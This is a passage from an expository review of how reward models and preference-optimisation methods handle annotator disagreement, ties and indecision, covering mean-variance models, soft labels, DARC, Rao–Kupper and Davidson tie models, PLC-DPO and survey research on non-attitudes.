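Suppose the short necklace answer has a mean of 1.4 and a standard deviation of 1.0, and the long one has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 1.3. The means differ by 1 and the combined standard deviation is 1.64, so the model predicts that 73 percent of people will choose the short answer.

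Multiplying all four numbers by ten gives the same prediction, so the spread can't be estimated from labels on a single pair. Estimating it takes comparisons across many pairs. An answer that divides people sometimes loses to poor answers and sometimes beats excellent ones, and a large spread, σ, accounts for both. Unlike uncertainty caused by a shortage of data, this spread doesn't shrink as more labels arrive.

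Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the idea on Anthropic's dialogue data, where some labels record which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful. The prompts revealed which standard the annotators had used, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. They then measured how much of the variation in value each model attributed to the answers rather than to hidden context. The share was 89 percent for a model trained on helpfulness alone, 77 percent for harmlessness alone, and 53 percent for the mixture.

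The model clearly detected the conflict, but the researchers had introduced it deliberately. Helpfulness and harmlessness often require opposite responses to a dangerous request, which is a sharper conflict than a difference in taste about necklace advice.

### Learning from ties and strengths of preference

Zhang and colleagues applied the approach to naturally occurring disagreements in two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Their model keeps the mean and variance but also learns from MultiPref's ties and its distinction between slight and significant preferences. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators rated the helpfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted a one-point difference between an annotator's ratings of two answers as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

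The model converts the difference between the two draws into a label. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction is a tie, from 0.5 up to 1.5 is a slight preference, and 1.5 or more is a significant one. These cut-offs give the scores a fixed scale, so the labels on a single pair can reflect the spread.

Suppose two answers have equal means. If the difference between the draws has a standard deviation of 0.5, the model predicts 68 percent ties and almost no significant preferences. If the standard deviation is 3, it predicts 13 percent ties and 31 percent significant preferences in each direction. If annotators had to choose one answer, the labels would split evenly in both cases.

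Zhang and colleagues also drop the assumption that the two draws are independent. If the answers are alike, an annotator who dislikes one will probably dislike the other. The variance of the difference becomes

σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B,

where ρ is the share of annotators who called the pair a tie, multiplied by a constant between 0 and 1 that the researchers tuned. With both standard deviations at 1.5, raising ρ from 0 to 0.5 cuts the standard deviation of the difference from 2.1 to 1.5. The model uses ρ only in training, because it needs the annotators' labels to calculate it.

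Finally, the model trains on all the labels together instead of the majority's choice. Suppose two annotators significantly prefer the short necklace answer, one slightly prefers it, and one significantly prefers the long answer. The target is then 50 percent, 25 percent and 25 percent for those three labels, and zero for the other two. Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between target and prediction,

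Σ p log(p/q),

where p is the share of annotators who gave a label and q is the model's predicted share. The divergence is zero when the prediction matches the annotators exactly.

### How well these models find contested pairs

Zhang and colleagues trained versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each dataset and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each. They measured how often each model ranked two answers as an annotator had (preference accuracy) and how well it identified contested pairs, defined here as pairs with significant preferences in both directions.

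Their measure of detection is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen contested pair gets a higher disagreement score than a randomly chosen uncontested pair, so 0.5 is chance. For Bradley–Terry models, a smaller margin counted as a sign of disagreement. For mean-variance models, a small difference in means relative to the two standard deviations did. HelpSteer2's separate ratings also made it possible to use a rating classifier, which predicts the share of annotators who will give an answer each rating from 1 to 5. For this classifier, a high probability of both 1s and 5s counted as a sign of disagreement.

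| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean-variance, Siththaranjan and colleagues' loss | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean-variance, KL loss | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Rating classifier | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

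The Bradley–Terry models did slightly worse than chance at detecting disagreement, even when trained on every annotator's label. A model trained to predict HelpSteer2's merged ratings directly showed the same weakness. Its scores for the two answers differed by 1.57 points on average when annotators agreed and by 1.34 points when annotators had significant preferences for opposite answers.

The KL version of the mean-variance model matched the best Bradley–Terry model's accuracy on both datasets, so learning the spread did not make its rankings worse. But it detects contested pairs only modestly well. About 11 percent of MultiPref pairs have significant preferences in both directions. If the disagreement scores are roughly normally distributed, then at an AUROC of 0.615, flagging the highest-scoring fifth of pairs would catch about three in ten contested pairs, and about five in six flagged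 pairs would be false alarms.

The test sets are also small. If 11 percent of 500 pairs are contested, that is only about 55 pairs, which gives the AUROC a standard error of roughly 0.04. The mean-variance model probably beats chance, but the difference between 0.549 and 0.615 is less certain.

Another result from the same experiment makes the advantage look even smaller. Nemotron-70B, a much larger reward model that gives single scores, had an AUROC of 0.400 on MultiPref. That is well below chance, so treating a large margin as the sign of disagreement would raise it to 0.600, almost the same as the mean-variance model. This reversed rule might not hold on other data, but on MultiPref it would detect disagreement nearly as well as the learned spread does.

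### Soft labels

Developers can also preserve disagreement without changing the reward model. A soft label replaces the single winner with a target probability. If a share q of annotators chose answer A, the loss for the pair is

−q log σ(m) − (1 − q) log σ(−m),

where m is the margin in favour of A. The loss is lowest when the model's predicted share for A equals q. Label-smoothed DPO uses the same formula but softens every label by the same amount, whether people agreed or not.

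*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) says developers can obtain soft labels either by counting several people's ordinary labels or by asking each person for a probability. A probability could record ambivalence that a single choice would hide. An annotator who sees merit in both necklace answers could report 55 percent for the short one.

A soft label based on counts has the same average loss as the separate labels it came from. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) therefore holds the annotators' distribution fixed and compares training on soft labels with training on a series of single labels drawn from that distribution. The order and randomness of training can still lead the two methods to different solutions. But a Bradley–Terry model trained on soft labels has the same target as one trained on all the separate labels, and Zhang and colleagues' results give little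 reason to expect it to identify contested pairs. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses soft labels from MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and two other datasets to train models that predict a standard deviation as well as a mean.

Evidence from text classification is mixed. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) trained models to find enthymemes, arguments that leave a step unstated. With soft labels, the model found 71 percent of implicit enthymemes, the cases on which annotators disagreed most, up from 61 percent. The training objective changed along with the labels, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of disagreement. In *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism in Arabic comments, soft-label models beat a simple word-frequency baseline at finding contested comments by only 0.01 to 0.08 AUROC.

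Some soft labels are computed from reward models and do not measure disagreement between people. In *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the same dialogue data, averaged their margins for each pair, and used the logistic function to turn the average into a target probability. In one pair, both answers to a request about starting a running routine were brief questions back to the user, and the average margin was almost zero. The soft label was therefore close to 50 percent, even though nobody had asked a second annotator. Wang and colleagues call such pairs ambiguous and group them by data quality, so their method belongs with the outlier view even though its loss looks the same.

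### Rewarding a model for predicting the split

Reinforcement learning can also train a language model to state the range of opinion directly. Wu, Wang and colleagues do this in *SHALA-LLM* (2026). They tested the method on emotion recognition and on natural language inference, where annotators judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The main dataset, ChaosNLI, has 100 labels for each of its 3,113 examples.

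The model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, writes out a probability for each possible label. Its reward is

H × (1 − D),

where D is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the model's probabilities and the annotators' shares. The distance is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for no overlap. H measures how evenly the annotators divided, from 0 when they were unanimous to 1 when every label was equally common, and its purpose is to give contested examples more influence.

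Training with SHALA-LLM reduced the average distance on ChaosNLI from 0.375 to 0.181. A comparison model, rewarded for the probability it gave to the majority label, ended at 0.477. That reward is highest when the model puts all its probability on one label, so it does not encourage the model to learn the split. SHALA-LLM also picked the majority label more accurately, as measured by F1, a score of classification quality (0.758 against 0.650). On GoEmotions, a dataset of Reddit comments, it again matched the annotators' shares more closely, but F1 was almost the same for both methods.

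Nearly all the improvement comes from rewarding the match. The distance on ChaosNLI was 0.192 without H and 0.181 with it, and this difference may be chance because Wu and colleagues report single training runs. The training algorithm also largely cancels H. It generates four responses to each example, subtracts their average reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation. H is the same for all four responses, so it multiplies the top and bottom equally. It has an effect only when annotators are unanimous or nearly so, because the rewards are then close to zero and the example contributes little or nothing.

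The trained model can also assign too much probability to a label that few annotators chose. On one contested example, 45 percent of annotators said the second sentence followed from the first, 38 percent said it contradicted it, and 17 percent said neither. Before training, the model predicted a contradiction with certainty. After training, it assigned a 50 percent probability to "neither". Preference pairs would be a harder test, because two open-ended answers can differ in many more ways than three fixed labels can describe.

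### Choosing one answer for people who disagree

A deployed model must still give one answer, and knowing that 27 percent of people would prefer the long necklace answer doesn't determine which one to send. A single-score reward model ranks the answers by Borda count, even though no one chose that rule. A distributional model leaves the rule open, so developers can choose it deliberately.

If a prompt has several readings, the chatbot can ask which one the user meant, or in the necklace case, whether the recipient usually wears gold or silver. It can also cover several readings in one reply. Zhang and colleagues regard both as reasonable responses to an underspecified prompt, although the LLM judge they tested gave clarifying questions lower scores. But asking delays the answer, and covering every reading makes the reply longer, and length was what divided people over the necklace answers.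 Neither approach helps much when people disagree about whether the model should comply with a request at all.

Developers can instead choose an answer that few people would strongly dislike. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a harmful answer from a model. They ranked answers by the 1st percentile of the predicted score distribution instead of the mean. An answer that is very helpful but harmful has a wide spread of predicted scores, so it drops in the ranking. Their standard reward model preferred the harmful answer on 25 percent of the jailbreak prompts. A distributional model that predicted probabilities for ten score levels did so on 32 percent when ranked by the mean and 13 percent when ranked by the 1st percentile. Its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons stayed at 66 percent. The improvement therefore came from ranking by the 1st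 percentile, since the distributional model did worse than the standard one when ranked by the mean.

Zou, Chen and colleagues apply a similar rule when a finished language model chooses among its own answers, in *DARC* (2026). The language model generates several candidates, each candidate receives several scores R, and DARC calculates

V = −(1/β) log(average of e^(−βR)).

A larger β gives low scores more weight. In the version that did best with human raters, DARC keeps every candidate whose V is close to the highest, then picks the one with the smallest standard deviation.

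Suppose five people rate the long necklace answer 10, 10, 9, 9 and 2, and the short one 7, 7, 8, 7 and 7. The long answer has the higher average, 8 against 7.2, but with β = 1 its V is 3.6 and the short answer's is 7.1, so DARC chooses the short one.

Zou and colleagues had five people rate each chosen answer from 0 to 10, without knowing which method had chosen it. The comparison method picked the candidate with the highest average score from a reward model.

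| Prompts | Method | Mean rating | Standard deviation between raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Highest average | 7.56 | 0.67 |
| All | DARC | 8.08 | 0.55 |
| Most contested fifth | Highest average | 7.62 | 1.00 |
| Most contested fifth | DARC | 8.34 | 0.65 |

One prompt asked how to transpose the product of two matrices. The comparison method chose a correct explanation with a long worked example. One rater gave it a 3 and called it repetitive, while another gave it an 8 and praised its thoroughness. DARC chose a shorter explanation that all five raters gave a 7 or 8.

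Collecting several human ratings for every candidate would be impractical, so DARC usually estimates disagreement by rewording each answer and measuring how much the reward model's score changes. These estimates only partly match human disagreement, with a rank correlation of 0.65 that fell to 0.41 after the researchers controlled for answer length and average score. On a riddle about overtaking a runner, the scores varied widely with the wording although the human raters agreed completely. On a probability question whose answer broke off partway, the scores did not change although the raters disagreed sharply.

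Sensitivity to wording may also reflect errors in the reward model rather than disagreement between raters. A score that changes when the meaning stays the same is unreliable, and a very high one may be a mistake. Avoiding answers with such scores would raise the average rating even if everybody had the same taste. Results for a language model trained with rDPO help separate the two effects, because DARC reduced the standard deviation between raters from 0.69 to 0.58 but left the mean rating almost unchanged, at 8.15 compared with 8.17.

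Choosing the least divisive answer also favors some people over others. In the necklace example, four people lose an answer they rated 9 or 10 because a fifth rated it 2. That is easy to defend if the low rating reflects a real harm, but much harder if it reflects impatience with long replies. Siththaranjan and colleagues see a similar danger in giving more weight to intense preferences. Doing so would help the students who need Pell Grants, but it could also let a small group with extreme views decide what everyone else receives.

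## The view that indecision is an answer of its own

A divided vote on the necklace pair can come from people who each know what they want, or from people who would rather not choose. A forced-choice task records both groups the same way. Some researchers therefore let people decline to choose, and build models that predict when they will.

### Why a person may decline to choose

McElfresh and colleagues turn several explanations of indecision into mathematical models. In each model, a person has a score S for each of three responses: choosing A, choosing B and declining. The person adds some random noise to each score and gives the response with the highest total. Under a standard assumption about the noise,

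P(response) = e^S(response) / [e^S(A) + e^S(B) + e^S(decline)].

The models differ in how they set the scores. Here u(A) is the value the person places on A, and λ is a threshold that can vary from person to person.

| Model | The person tends to decline when | Score for choosing A | Score for declining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-δ | the options are close in value | u(A) − u(B) | λ |
| Max-δ | the options are far apart in value | u(A) − u(B) | 2\|u(A) − u(B)\| − λ |
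| Min-U | both options are bad | u(A) | λ |
| Max-U | both options are good | u(A) | 2 × min[u(A), u(B)] − λ |
| Dom | neither option is better in every respect | smallest value of uₙ(A) − uₙ(B) | λ |

Swapping A and B gives the score for choosing B. In the last row, uₙ is the value of a single feature, such as brevity. McElfresh and colleagues find Max-δ counter-intuitive but include it for completeness.

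Min-δ and Dom can make opposite predictions. Suppose an annotator thinks the short necklace answer is 2 points better for brevity and 1 point worse for detail, so 1 point better overall. The chance of declining is 35 percent under Min-δ with λ = 0.5 and 67 percent under Dom with λ = 0. Now suppose the annotator cares twice as much about both features. The overall difference doubles, so the chance of declining falls to 18 percent under Min-δ. The conflict also doubles, so the chance rises to 87 percent under Dom.

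Experiments on consumer choice suggest that closeness is not the only cause of indecision. Tversky and Shafir (1992), in *Choice under Conflict*, found that people were more likely to put off a decision when the options conflicted, and that improving the options could have the same effect. Min-δ cannot explain the second finding if every option improves by the same amount, but Max-U can.

### What undecided people do when they have to choose

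McElfresh and colleagues also model what happens when nobody may decline. An undecided person has two ways to produce an answer. With probability q, they think again until they reach a preference, and otherwise they pick at random. The chance of a label for A is then

P(A) + P(decline) × [q × P(A) / (P(A) + P(B)) + (1 − q)/2],

where the probabilities inside the formula are the ones that apply when declining is allowed.

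In their first study, participants answered 15 questions about which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. They saw each patient's age, alcohol consumption and number of dependent children. One group could answer "flip a coin" and the other had to choose a patient. The "majority patient" in the table is the one who got more votes on a question. Both groups favored the same patient on every question.

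| Group | Votes for majority patient | Votes for minority patient | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 people who could flip a coin | 581 | 74 | 275 |
| 60 people who had to choose | 751 | 149 | – |

Two common ways to handle the 275 coin flips are to drop them or to split each one evenly between the two patients. Dropping them gives the majority patients 89 percent of the votes, and splitting them gives 77 percent. When people had to choose, the share was 83 percent. These shares correspond to Bradley–Terry margins of 2.1, 1.2 and 1.6, so the treatment of indecision changes the size of the preference a model would learn.

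McElfresh and colleagues reject both treatments at the 1 percent level. Their test counts every vote as independent, although each person cast 15, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than that. If the two groups are comparable, about 71 percent of the undecided answers (with a standard error of at least 5 percentage points) would have gone to the majority patient under forced choice. In the two-stage model, this gives a q of about 0.54, which means undecided people think again slightly more often than they pick at random.

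The totals hide large differences between questions. On question 10, 35 of the 62 people who could flip a coin did so, 22 chose one patient and 5 chose the other. Among those who had to choose, the vote was 54 to 6. A reward model trained on the forced labels would learn a margin of about 2.2, a strong preference, on a question that most people left to chance when they could.

McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. When people had to choose between them, they overwhelmingly picked the lighter drinker. When they could flip a coin instead, most did. They evidently saw the difference but did not think it should decide who gets a kidney. An allocation system that follows the labels from the forced choices would refuse the heavier drinker every time, whereas a coin flip would give that patient an even chance.

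The margin of a forced vote therefore doesn't prove whether people were willing or reluctant to choose. On question 4, only 9 people flipped a coin, but the forced vote was a fairly close 42 to 18. Across the 15 questions, the correlation between the number of coin flips and the size of the forced majority is zero to two decimal places. Fifteen questions are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but in this study the forced labels gave no indication of which questions people wanted to avoid.

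### Which explanation fits people's answers

The second study was larger and tested the models on individual people. Each participant compared 40 pairs of patients with randomly generated features. Among those who passed the attention checks, 132 had the coin-flip option and 132 did not. McElfresh and colleagues fitted each model to half of a person's answers and tested it on the other half. They left out 26 people who never flipped a coin, since those answers could not show why someone declines to choose.

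The table gives the number of people whose held-out answers each model predicted best. It also gives the typical probability each model assigned to the answer a person gave, calculated from the study's median log-likelihoods.

| Model | Best for, coin allowed (of 106) | Typical probability | Best for, forced choice (of 132) | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-δ (too close) | 29 | 43% | 26 | 63% |
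| Max-δ (too far apart) | 11 | 41% | 31 | 63% |
| Min-U (both bad) | 8 | 41% | 1 | 57% |
| Max-U (both good) | 22 | 44% | 1 | 58% |
| Dom (conflict) | 0 | 39% | 2 | 56% |
| Standard logit | 5 | 41% | 4 | 58% |
| Random answers | 1 | 33% | 6 | 50% |
| Neural network | 30 | 32% | 61 | 61% |

No single cause explains everyone's indecision. Among people who could flip a coin, Min-δ and Max-U did best of the five indecision models, but the typical probabilities are so close that 20 test answers per person are barely enough to distinguish the models. The neural network was the best model for some people but very poor for others, because it overfitted the 20 answers it was trained on.

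Dom's poor performance doesn't show that conflict is unimportant. Dom makes declining to choose depend entirely on each option's worst feature, so a trivial disadvantage in drinking can outweigh a large advantage in age. McElfresh and colleagues note that other models of conflict are possible.

They also found that Min-δ and Max-δ fitted the forced choices better than the standard logit model, and took this as a sign that indecision influences answers even when people have no way to express it. But the two models explain indecision in opposite ways and fitted the forced choices equally well, so neither explanation seems to account for the better fit. It may instead come from the scale of the scores. In both models, the gap between the scores for A and B is twice the difference in value, while in the logit, Min-U and Max-U models it equals that difference. The fitting program restricted the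 weight on each feature to between −1 and 1, so Min-δ and Max-δ could represent sharper preferences than the others.

The same models can predict a group's answers. Trained on 100 people's answers, the neural network assigned a typical probability of 46 percent to held-out answers from the wider population, compared with 42 percent for Min-δ and 39 percent for the logit model. With only 20 people, the network overfitted again, and Max-U and a mixture of two indecision models did best.

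### "Tie" and "both are bad"

Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors enter a prompt and see answers from two anonymous models. They can pick a winner or vote "tie" or "both are bad". The "both are bad" option closely matches Min-U. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) assumes that voters choose it when neither answer reaches their personal quality threshold.

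They studied 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on models that did not change during that time. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes, which averaged 17 percent over the whole period, rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. The share of votes for a winner fell to match, while the share of ties did not change. In 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the votes for a winner also stayed flat. Individual voters also chose "both are bad" more often over time, so the arrival of stricter voters can't explain all of the rise.

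Voters were becoming harder to satisfy, but their view of which model was better was not changing. If the website had offered a single "can't choose" button, the same data would have shown a steady rise in indecision. A model that treats indecision as a sign that two answers are close would then have inferred that the answers were becoming more alike.

Ordinary ties are also hard to interpret. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* that 30 to 40 percent of votes in three arena datasets were draws. Rating systems usually respond to a draw by moving the two models' ratings closer together. Leaving out those updates improved predictions of later votes by 0.5 to 3 percent, depending on the rating system. Draws were 37 percent more likely on the easiest prompts and 35 percent more likely on the most objective ones, but little more likely when the two models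 had similar ratings.

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports contrary evidence. The median tie rate was 11 percent across pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes, but 21 percent for pairs that were almost evenly matched. The two analyses may count different votes as ties, since their overall tie rates are so far apart. Both also measure how close the models are, while Min-δ concerns the two answers the voter sees. Equally rated models can give very different answers to a hard question. On an easy sum, a weak model can give the same correct answer as a strong one, and a tie on such an easy prompt also fits Max-U, because both answers are probably good.

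Some developers distinguish between kinds of tie. *SoliReward* (2025), on reward models for generated video, trains a model to give equal scores to two videos that annotators consider equally good. It does not do this when both are bad, because that would make the model less able to tell videos apart. *EditReward* (2025), on image editing, replaces a tie with two opposite labels when each image is better on a different quality. In a Bradley–Terry model with one score per image, those labels pull the difference between the scores toward zero, so the model can't represent the trade-off unless it scores each quality separately.

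### Two statistical models of ties

Statisticians added ties to the Bradley–Terry model decades ago. In the version that Rao and Kupper proposed in 1967, a judge perceives the difference between two items imperfectly and calls a tie when the perceived difference is below a threshold α. If m is the margin in favour of A,

P(A wins) = σ(m − α)

P(tie) = (e^(2α) − 1) × σ(m − α) × σ(−m − α).

Davidson's 1970 model starts from a rule about ratios. The odds of A winning rather than B should be e^m, as in the Bradley–Terry model, however often people call a tie. Davidson also made the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning, which gives

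P(A wins) = e^(m/2) / Z and P(tie) = 2ν / Z, where Z = e^(m/2) + e^(−m/2) + 2ν.

The parameter ν controls how common ties are. With α = log 3 and ν = 1, two equal answers tie half the time under either model.

| Margin | Rao–Kupper: A wins / tie / B wins | Davidson: A wins / tie / B wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% / 50% / 25% | 25% / 50% / 25% |
| 1 | 48% / 42% / 11% | 39% / 47% / 14% |
| 3 | 87% / 11% / 2% | 67% / 30% / 3% |

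The Rao–Kupper and Davidson models both treat a tie as evidence that the margin is small, but the evidence is stronger under Rao–Kupper. In that model, P(tie) is a constant times P(A wins) × P(B wins), so training on a tie has the same effect as training on one win for each answer. In Davidson's model, it has the effect of half a win for each. When the predicted margin is 3, a tie produces a gradient towards zero of size 0.85 under Rao–Kupper and 0.32 under Davidson.

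The kidney study allows a rough test of both models. If we fit each one to the pooled totals from the group that could flip a coin, then remove the tie option by setting α or ν to zero, Davidson's model predicts that 89 percent of forced votes will go to the majority patients. Dropping the coin flips gives the same figure, as the rule about ratios requires. The Rao–Kupper model predicts 81 percent, closer to the actual 83 percent. But on question 10, where most people flipped a coin, Rao–Kupper predicts 71 percent, Davidson predicts 81, and the actual share was 90. A model that treats declining to choose as a sign that the options are close will underestimate the forced majority when people can see a difference but don't want to act on it.

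### Training DPO on ties

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, put these formulas into DPO in place of the Bradley–Terry model. The loss is −log P(A wins) when A is labeled the winner and −log P(tie) when the label is a tie. The margin still comes from the language model's probabilities. Training on a label with a winner increases the margin, while training on a tie moves it closer to zero.

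The researchers tested the method on translation and summarization. A model produced 32 translations of each sentence, and an automatic metric scored them. The best and worst formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. The summarization data had no such scores, so they first trained an ordinary DPO model and then treated the pair with the smallest margin for each prompt as a tie.

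Ordinary DPO did worse when the tied pairs were added with one answer marked as the winner. The two new versions could train on ties without getting worse. In one summarization test, as judged by a reward model, ordinary DPO trained on all the pairs beat human-written summaries 59 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for the Rao–Kupper version and 69 percent for the Davidson version. The new versions did about as well as DPO trained only on clear pairs and stayed closer to the starting model.

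Chen and colleagues found that dropping ties from the training data does not leave a model neutral about them. The DPO model trained only on clear pairs strongly preferred one answer in most of the tied pairs it had not seen. Its margins on those pairs had a standard deviation of 13, compared with 1.3 for the Rao–Kupper version. If developers discard the pairs on which annotators could not choose, the language model may still learn a firm preference on similar pairs from the remaining data.

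The version of the paper published in 2025 also reports improvements over DPO in translation and mathematical reasoning. *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2025) develops another form of DPO with a tie option, also based on an extended Bradley–Terry model.

The ties in the 2024 experiments came from automatic scores, not from people who declined to choose. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that annotation guidelines usually rule ties out. Their results therefore concern answers that are close in measured quality. A person torn between two very different answers could press the same "tie" button, and the model would learn that the answers are equally good.

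### PLC-DPO: clean, flipped or tied

Most preference datasets don't let annotators record a tie, so a method that uses ties has to infer them. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) assigns each recorded label a mixture of three hidden states. A "clean" label favours the right answer, a "flip" favours the wrong one, and a "tie" should not push the model strongly either way.

The evidence for each state is the DPO margin m of the model in training, measured in favour of the recorded answer. The method subtracts a running average of recent margins and divides by their standard deviation to get a standardized margin z. It then gives the states these scores:

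- clean: log p(clean) + z/τ₁
- flip: log p(flip) − z/τ₁
- tie: log p(tie) − |z|/τ₂

The p terms are starting weights, and τ₁ and τ₂ control how quickly the weights respond to the evidence. The method converts the scores into three weights that add up to one, using the same formula that turned scores into probabilities for the kidney choices. If the three states start with equal weights and τ₁ and τ₂ have Cho and colleagues' default values of 0.55 and 1.15, the weights for a label with z = 1 are 91 percent for clean, 2 percent for flip and 6 percent for tie. At z = 0, each state has a third of the weight.

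Each state has its own loss:

- clean: −log σ(m), the ordinary DPO loss
- flip: −log σ(−m), the loss for the opposite label
- tie: log(1 + e^|m|), which is lowest when m is zero

The method takes a weighted average of the three losses, then mixes this corrected loss with the ordinary DPO loss. Training begins with ordinary DPO alone. After that, the corrected loss counts more for a label when one state has most of the weight.

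Under these rules, the tie state has little effect. If the three states start with equal weights, the tie weight is at most a third and is never the largest. It reaches a third only at z = 0, where all three weights are equal. Because no state stands out at that point, the method reverts to ordinary DPO, and the labels that look most like ties get no tie correction.

The standardized margin causes another problem because z = 0 marks an average margin rather than a margin of zero. Training on the recorded labels tends to make the average positive. If recent margins have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, a pair on which the model has no preference has a z of −1. With equal starting weights, the method assigns that pair a 91 percent probability of being a flip and a 6 percent probability of being a tie.

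### How well PLC-DPO works

Cho and colleagues compared PLC-DPO with five other methods across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark. Each score is a win rate against DPO trained on the same data, so 50 percent means no improvement. A reward model was the judge except in one smaller check. PLC-DPO had a mean win rate of 60.5 percent, and the next-best method had 55.5 percent. Cho and colleagues call that second method rDPO but cite work on controlling answer length for it, so it may not be the rDPO of Chowdhury and colleagues.

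Almost all of PLC-DPO's improvement over ordinary DPO came from two of the four training datasets. It averaged 60.7 percent on UltraFeedback, just ahead of ROPO's 59.6, and 74.3 percent on HH-Golden, where rDPO reached 78.9. On the other two datasets it scored 50.6 and 50.2 percent, level with ordinary DPO. Its overall mean was high because it was consistent, whereas each of its closest rivals did badly on at least one dataset.

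In an experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B, the full method averaged 59.0 percent over four benchmarks. Removing the flip state lowered this to 51.6 percent, while removing the tie state lowered it only to 57.6 percent. Most of the benefit comes from reversing labels, which is the outlier view's remedy.

To test the tie state, Cho and colleagues replaced up to 30 percent of the UltraFeedback pairs with pairs of equally rated answers and picked the "winner" at random. As the share of added ties rose from zero to 30 percent, PLC-DPO's win rate against DPO rose from 58.3 to 68.5 percent, while the win rate of RE-PO, which has no tie state, rose from 46.8 to 51.6 percent. PLC-DPO handled ties better than the other two methods.

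The weights suggest that it does so without identifying the added ties. A version trained on the original data gave these ties an average tie weight of 0.094, compared with 0.084 for the other pairs. The flip weight differed more, at 0.194 for the added ties and 0.127 for the other pairs, and separated the two groups slightly better. Because the winner of each added tie is random, the model disfavours the recorded label about half the time, so the flip state can limit much of the damage without the tie state.

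Cho and colleagues also applied this version to 10,461 pairs from MultiPref, without further training. The average tie weight was 0.081 when annotators were unanimous, 0.090 when they disagreed, and 0.100 when "tie" was the most common answer. These averages rise in the expected order, and the differences are too consistent to be chance, but they are small. Even when "tie" was the most common answer, the tie state received only a tenth of the weight on average.

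### An unsure model and an undecided person

Cho and colleagues call a pair of answers a tie if the answers are similarly good, if they are similarly bad, or if the model's margin "provides insufficient directional evidence". The first two conditions concern the answers, but the third concerns the model in training and can hold even when every annotator would choose the same answer without hesitation. For example, a small model may miss a subtle error in a medical answer that every doctor would spot.

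The opposite mismatch is also possible. A model trained on forced choices like those in question 10 would learn a large margin, because 90 percent of the labels agree, and would therefore give the tie state very little weight. Yet most people who had the option to flip a coin on that question took it. The model's confidence would accurately summarize the forced labels, but those labels don't record people's reluctance to choose.

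Earlier evidence gives little reason to expect the margin to show which pairs people disagree on. Zhang and colleagues found that small Bradley–Terry margins were no better than chance at identifying contested pairs in MultiPref, and PLC-DPO relies on the same kind of signal. The signal can also mislead about which labels were flipped. When Cho and colleagues reversed 5 percent of the labels, choosing hard pairs, the reversed labels got a lower average flip weight (0.07) than the untouched ones (0.28).

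In the method's defence, a cautious update may be sensible when the model has little evidence for either answer, whatever the annotator felt. Cho and colleagues say that their weights indicate which correction to apply and don't establish that a label is clean, flipped or tied. They also tested whether early mistakes reinforce themselves, which is a risk when a model grades its own training data. Lengthening the initial period of ordinary DPO hardly changed how well the method detected reversed labels.

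That defence supports PLC-DPO as a training method but not as a measure of human indecision. Measuring indecision requires asking people, preferably with separate answers for "both are good", "both are bad" and "each is better in some way". Even then, someone with no opinion could choose any of the three.

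## The view that some labels record no settled preference

Methods that correct errors or learn the range of opinion assume that each annotator has an opinion to record. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that researchers should check this assumption before deciding how to combine the labels.

Proponents of this view are concerned with judgements of harm, political neutrality, emotional support or controversial advice, which annotators may never have considered before the labelling task. They expect people to have stable preferences where one answer is clearly better than the other, and they don't claim that most labels record no settled preference.

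### Survey answers without opinions

The idea comes from political surveys. *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (Converse, 1964) used interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many switched sides between interviews. If they had been changing their minds, the changes should have accumulated, making the 1956 answers worse than the 1958 answers at predicting those from 1960. Converse found that on most issues the 1956 and 1958 answers predicted the 1960 answers about equally well.

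A mixture of firm opinions and guesses would produce this pattern. Suppose 30 percent of people have a fixed view on a policy and the other 70 percent choose between two answers at random each time, with equal probability. Then 65 percent of people will give the same answer twice, whether the interviews are two years apart or four. A model of this kind closely fitted Converse's data on one question, which was about leaving electric power and housing to private business. Converse called such answers "non-attitudes", a term the biographical article *Philip Converse* dates to a 1970 essay.

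John Zaller gave a less bleak account in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), in which people hold many considerations about an issue, some of them conflicting, and answer from whichever come to mind. If someone has three considerations in favour of a policy and one against, and answers from one of them at random, they will support the policy three times in four. Their answers vary even though their considerations stay the same.

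Looking back on the book, Zaller still thought the core of the model was sound, but wrote that it understated opinions that citizens may be unable to articulate in a survey. An unstable answer doesn't prove that the person has no view.

### Preferences that depend on how somebody asks

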